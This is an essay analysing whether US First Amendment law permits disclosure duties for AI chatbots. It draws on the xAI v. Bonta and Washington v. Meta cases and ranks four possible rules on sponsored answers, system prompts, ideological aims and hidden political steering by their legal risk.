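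The main test of an AI transparency law so far concerns training data. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including where it came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI, which already publishes Grok's prompts voluntarily, sued to block the law.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request on 4 March. As Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare models on the market. A court could apply the same reasoning to a prompt-disclosure law. But Bernal chose the stricter *Central Hudson* test over the *Zauderer* test, because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only for misleading advertising. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" once the case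 developed further.

xAI argued that California's real aim was to root out bias in AI. Bernal rejected this because the language about bias came from a supporter's testimony, and nothing in the law itself asked companies about bias or tried to influence their models' answers. A law on covert political steering couldn't rely on that defence so easily, because political bias would be its subject. Its sponsors would also have to watch what they said in public. EFF and its co-signers warn that a motive of suppressing speech can itself make a government action unconstitutional, so a speech promising to clean up "woke" or right-wing chatbots could become evidence against the law.

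Free-speech advocates as well as consumer groups have supported California in the appeal. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that governments should have "substantial leeway" to require accurate information about commercial products. Another supporting brief was joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse Bernal's decision, and the court had published no ruling ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

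That month, the same court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. But it temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. This is at least compatible with a line between facts and judgments, because describing financial risk takes more interpretation than measuring a company's own emissions.

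### Whether the duty can fall on the carrier

Sponsorship rules often make the business that carries a message disclose who paid for it. Two courts have disagreed about doing this online.

After Russian interference in the 2016 election, Maryland required large websites, including newspapers' sites, to publish who had bought each political advertisement and for how much. The *Washington Post* and other newspapers sued. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and neighbouring states, blocked the law as it applied to the newspapers. The court concluded that the law failed even exacting scrutiny because it "burdens too much and furthers too little".

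The court reasoned that candidates will put up with paperwork to keep advertising because they want to win, but a website that sells political ads for money will stop if the paperwork costs more than the ads bring in. A disclosure rule for websites can therefore reduce political speech. But the court limited its ruling to news outlets and declined to give a view on social media.

Washington State's law is more demanding. Any member of the public can ask a platform for the details of a political advertisement, including who paid for it, exactly how much it cost, whom it targeted and how many times it appeared. The platform has two business days to reply. Between 2019 and 2021, three people made 12 requests to Meta, which admitted that its responses were incomplete.

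A trial judge counted each advertisement in each request as a separate violation, for a total of 822. The maximum penalty of $10,000 each came to $8.22 million, which the judge tripled to $24.66 million because Meta had acted intentionally. Legal costs brought the bill to about $35.2 million. Meta's *Application to the Hon. Elena Kagan for an Extension of Time* (2026) notes that the 822 violations involved 411 advertisements, each counted twice because two requests covered it.

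On 18 June 2026, six of the Washington Supreme Court's nine justices found no First Amendment violation in *State of Washington v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, but they split evenly on which test to apply. Three applied exacting scrutiny, and three preferred a more lenient test because selling advertising is commercial. The three dissenters thought strict scrutiny probably applied and would have sent the case back for more evidence about the burden on Meta. The penalty stood because no majority agreed on it.

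Meta's argument about the burden was weakened by its failure to estimate its own costs, even after more than two years of exchanging evidence. The state's expert estimated that Meta could comply for about $200,000 by adding a Washington section to the public ad archive it already runs. Meta had better evidence that the law discourages political advertising, since both it and Google had stopped accepting political ads in the state. The lead opinion called Meta's ban "self-imposed", which seems too dismissive because the Fourth Circuit had worried about exactly this reaction.

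In October, a state judge paused an order requiring Meta to comply fully, according to Law360's *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid*. On 13 November, Meta asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing in its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that the Washington decision conflicts with *McManus*. By early December, the Court had not announced whether it would.

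A chatbot company that takes money to change its answers deserves less sympathy than the *Post* or Meta. They displayed advertisements that customers had written, while the chatbot company would write the message itself and know exactly what it had sold. If the notice requirement led it to stop selling such answers, the public would lose some secretly sponsored answers, which is a smaller loss than losing a local candidate's cheap Facebook advertisements.

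The argument about incentives is weaker still when an owner steers a chatbot out of conviction. Like a candidate, that owner wants to influence the vote and may well accept some paperwork to keep doing so. The company would do better to argue that it resembles a newspaper, the kind of business *McManus* protected. If a law applied Washington's two-day deadline to records of individual answers, any chatbot company could make a strong case that the burden was excessive.

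Broadcasters have had to follow rules like these for decades. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court gave the government more room to regulate them because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one, and each station held a public licence. In *McConnell v. FEC* (2003), it upheld a requirement that stations keep records of requests for political airtime, partly because compliance would take one broadcaster only six or seven hours a year. But the Court refused in 1997 to extend the scarcity argument to the internet, so Congress could borrow Section 317's wording for chatbots but would need a different constitutional defence, based on informing voters or customers.

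### Four duties ranked by legal risk

| Possible duty | Test a court would probably use | Risk that a court blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a sponsor who paid to change the answers | Exacting scrutiny, or one of the commercial tests | Low near an election, moderate at other times |
| Publishing an existing system prompt | *Central Hudson*, possibly *Zauderer* | Moderate |
| Announcing one's own ideological aims | Strict scrutiny | High |
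| Banning hidden steering | Strict scrutiny | Very high |

These are estimates, and the pending xAI and Meta cases could change them. A Supreme Court ruling for Meta would mostly threaten the sponsor rule, while a broad Ninth Circuit ruling for xAI would mostly threaten the requirement to publish prompts.

### Naming a paying sponsor

The best argument for this duty is that it requires a company to disclose only a fact, whether a campaign paid to change the chatbot's answers, and leaves the company's opinions alone. *Citizens United* supports telling voters about such payments. A company can also avoid the notice by refusing the money.

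The duty is easier to challenge when no vote is near. The advertisements in *Citizens United* concerned a presidential candidate, but a lobby might pay to promote universal basic income in a year when nobody is voting on it. The government would then have a weaker interest in informing voters, and the lobby could more plausibly compare itself to McIntyre.

Meta goes much further in its August application, arguing that only the interest in preventing corruption can justify a burden on political speech. If the Supreme Court agreed, disclosure rules for ballot measures would be especially vulnerable, because a measure has no officeholder to bribe. But Meta bases this argument on *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. FEC*, a 2026 decision about party spending, and spending limits restrict speech more than disclosure does. In *Citizens United*, the Court upheld disclaimers because voters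 benefit from the information, and the Washington justices who applied exacting scrutiny relied on that reasoning.

A court could still strike down the rule if the notice were badly designed. In *NIFLA* the Court objected that a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government notice in as many as 13 languages. Coleman (2026), testifying for FIRE in Kentucky, cited a 2024 ruling in which a federal court objected to both the restrictions and the required disclosures in California's law on election deepfakes. One line naming the sponsor, with a link to the details, would be much easier to defend than a paragraph repeated above every answer.

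### Publishing an existing system prompt

EFF and its co-signers make the best case for this duty. They think it could survive even if the prompt itself is protected speech, because the company has already written the text. The Ninth Circuit's remark about existing moderation policies also supports the duty, as does Bernal's view that information for comparing AI models is commercial.

The opposing argument is that a prompt is an editorial document. A law requiring newspapers to publish every instruction their editors give to reporters would probably be struck down, and AI companies could cite *Moody* to claim the same protection. The Supreme Court has allowed some intrusion into editorial decisions. In *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), it let a libel plaintiff question a television producer about how he had made a programme. But that questioning was meant to produce evidence for one lawsuit, whereas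 a prompt disclosure law would apply even to companies that had not been accused of wrongdoing.

Lawmakers would also have to decide how much of the prompt companies must disclose. A duty limited to political instructions would look more like content regulation. If the law covered the whole prompt, a company could object under *Central Hudson* that the state was demanding pages about copyright, formatting and safety to find one slanted line. Requiring the whole prompt seems safer, as long as companies can withhold passages whose release would create a security risk.

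Companies would probably argue that a disclosure duty takes their property. xAI is also challenging AB 2013 under the Fifth Amendment, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. That amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, which can include trade secrets. Because Anthropic and xAI already publish prompts, their rivals would find it harder to argue that publishing theirs would be ruinous, much as Meta's own advertising archive undermined its complaints about cost.

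### Announcing one's own ideological aims

This duty would require a company to describe its politics, or to say that it had put them ahead of accuracy. EFF and its co-signers call that a profession of belief and compare it to a compulsory flag salute, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1943. They also cite a 2015 appeals court ruling that the government couldn't force companies to publicly condemn their own products over minerals from war zones.

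The best reply is Sayyed's. He thinks the free-speech problem comes mainly from making a company adopt the government's description, and that a rule limited to accurate, factual disclosure would avoid it. Such a rule could require "We have instructed this chatbot to argue against Measure 12," which tells users what the company did, but not "This chatbot puts ideology ahead of accuracy," which makes the company accept its critics' opinion of the chatbot.

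An intent disclosure of the first kind would therefore be less risky than a general statement of ideology, especially if the law let the company quote its own written instruction. It would still be riskier than publishing the prompt, because the company would have to show users the statement, and its subject might be too controversial for the *Zauderer* test under *NIFLA*. The state could cite the Ninth Circuit's mobile-phone decision in response, since the notice takes no position on whether Measure 12 is a good idea.

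If a company steered its chatbot through post-training, it would have no instruction to quote and would have to describe the model's politics in its own words, which would again bring the duty closer to requiring a confession of ideology. A law could instead require the company to disclose its written scoring guidelines, but that would raise roughly the same objections as publishing a prompt.

### Banning hidden steering

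A ban would carry the most legal risk because it would punish a company for the political content of its answers. Under *Moody*, the government may not correct a bias it sees in private expression. EFF and its co-signers imagine an agency ordering newspapers to stop letting undisclosed ideology influence their reporting, or else print a disclaimer that the agency approves. Most people would recognise that as censorship. The comparison is imperfect because readers expect newspapers to have opinions, while many chatbot users don't expect a secret instruction. Even so, a court applying strict scrutiny would ask whether a less restrictive rule could achieve the government's purpose, and a disclosure requirement plainly could.

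Supporters can reply that the ban covers only hidden steering and leaves companies free to argue for anything openly. Fraud is also one of the few kinds of speech the government has always been able to punish, and Sayyed notes that the Supreme Court repeated this in *Chiles v. Salazar* in March 2026. If a company told customers that its chatbot was neutral on ballot measures while instructing it to oppose one, the Constitution would be little obstacle to a fraud case.

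A disclosure duty is harder to defend when the company has promised nothing. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court protected even a man who had lied about winning the Medal of Honor, because the government has no general power to punish falsehood. A company's silence about a political instruction is harder to punish than a lie. A ban limited to companies that break a specific promise of neutrality would be much more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge, but Section 5 of the FTC Act already lets the FTC act against those companies.
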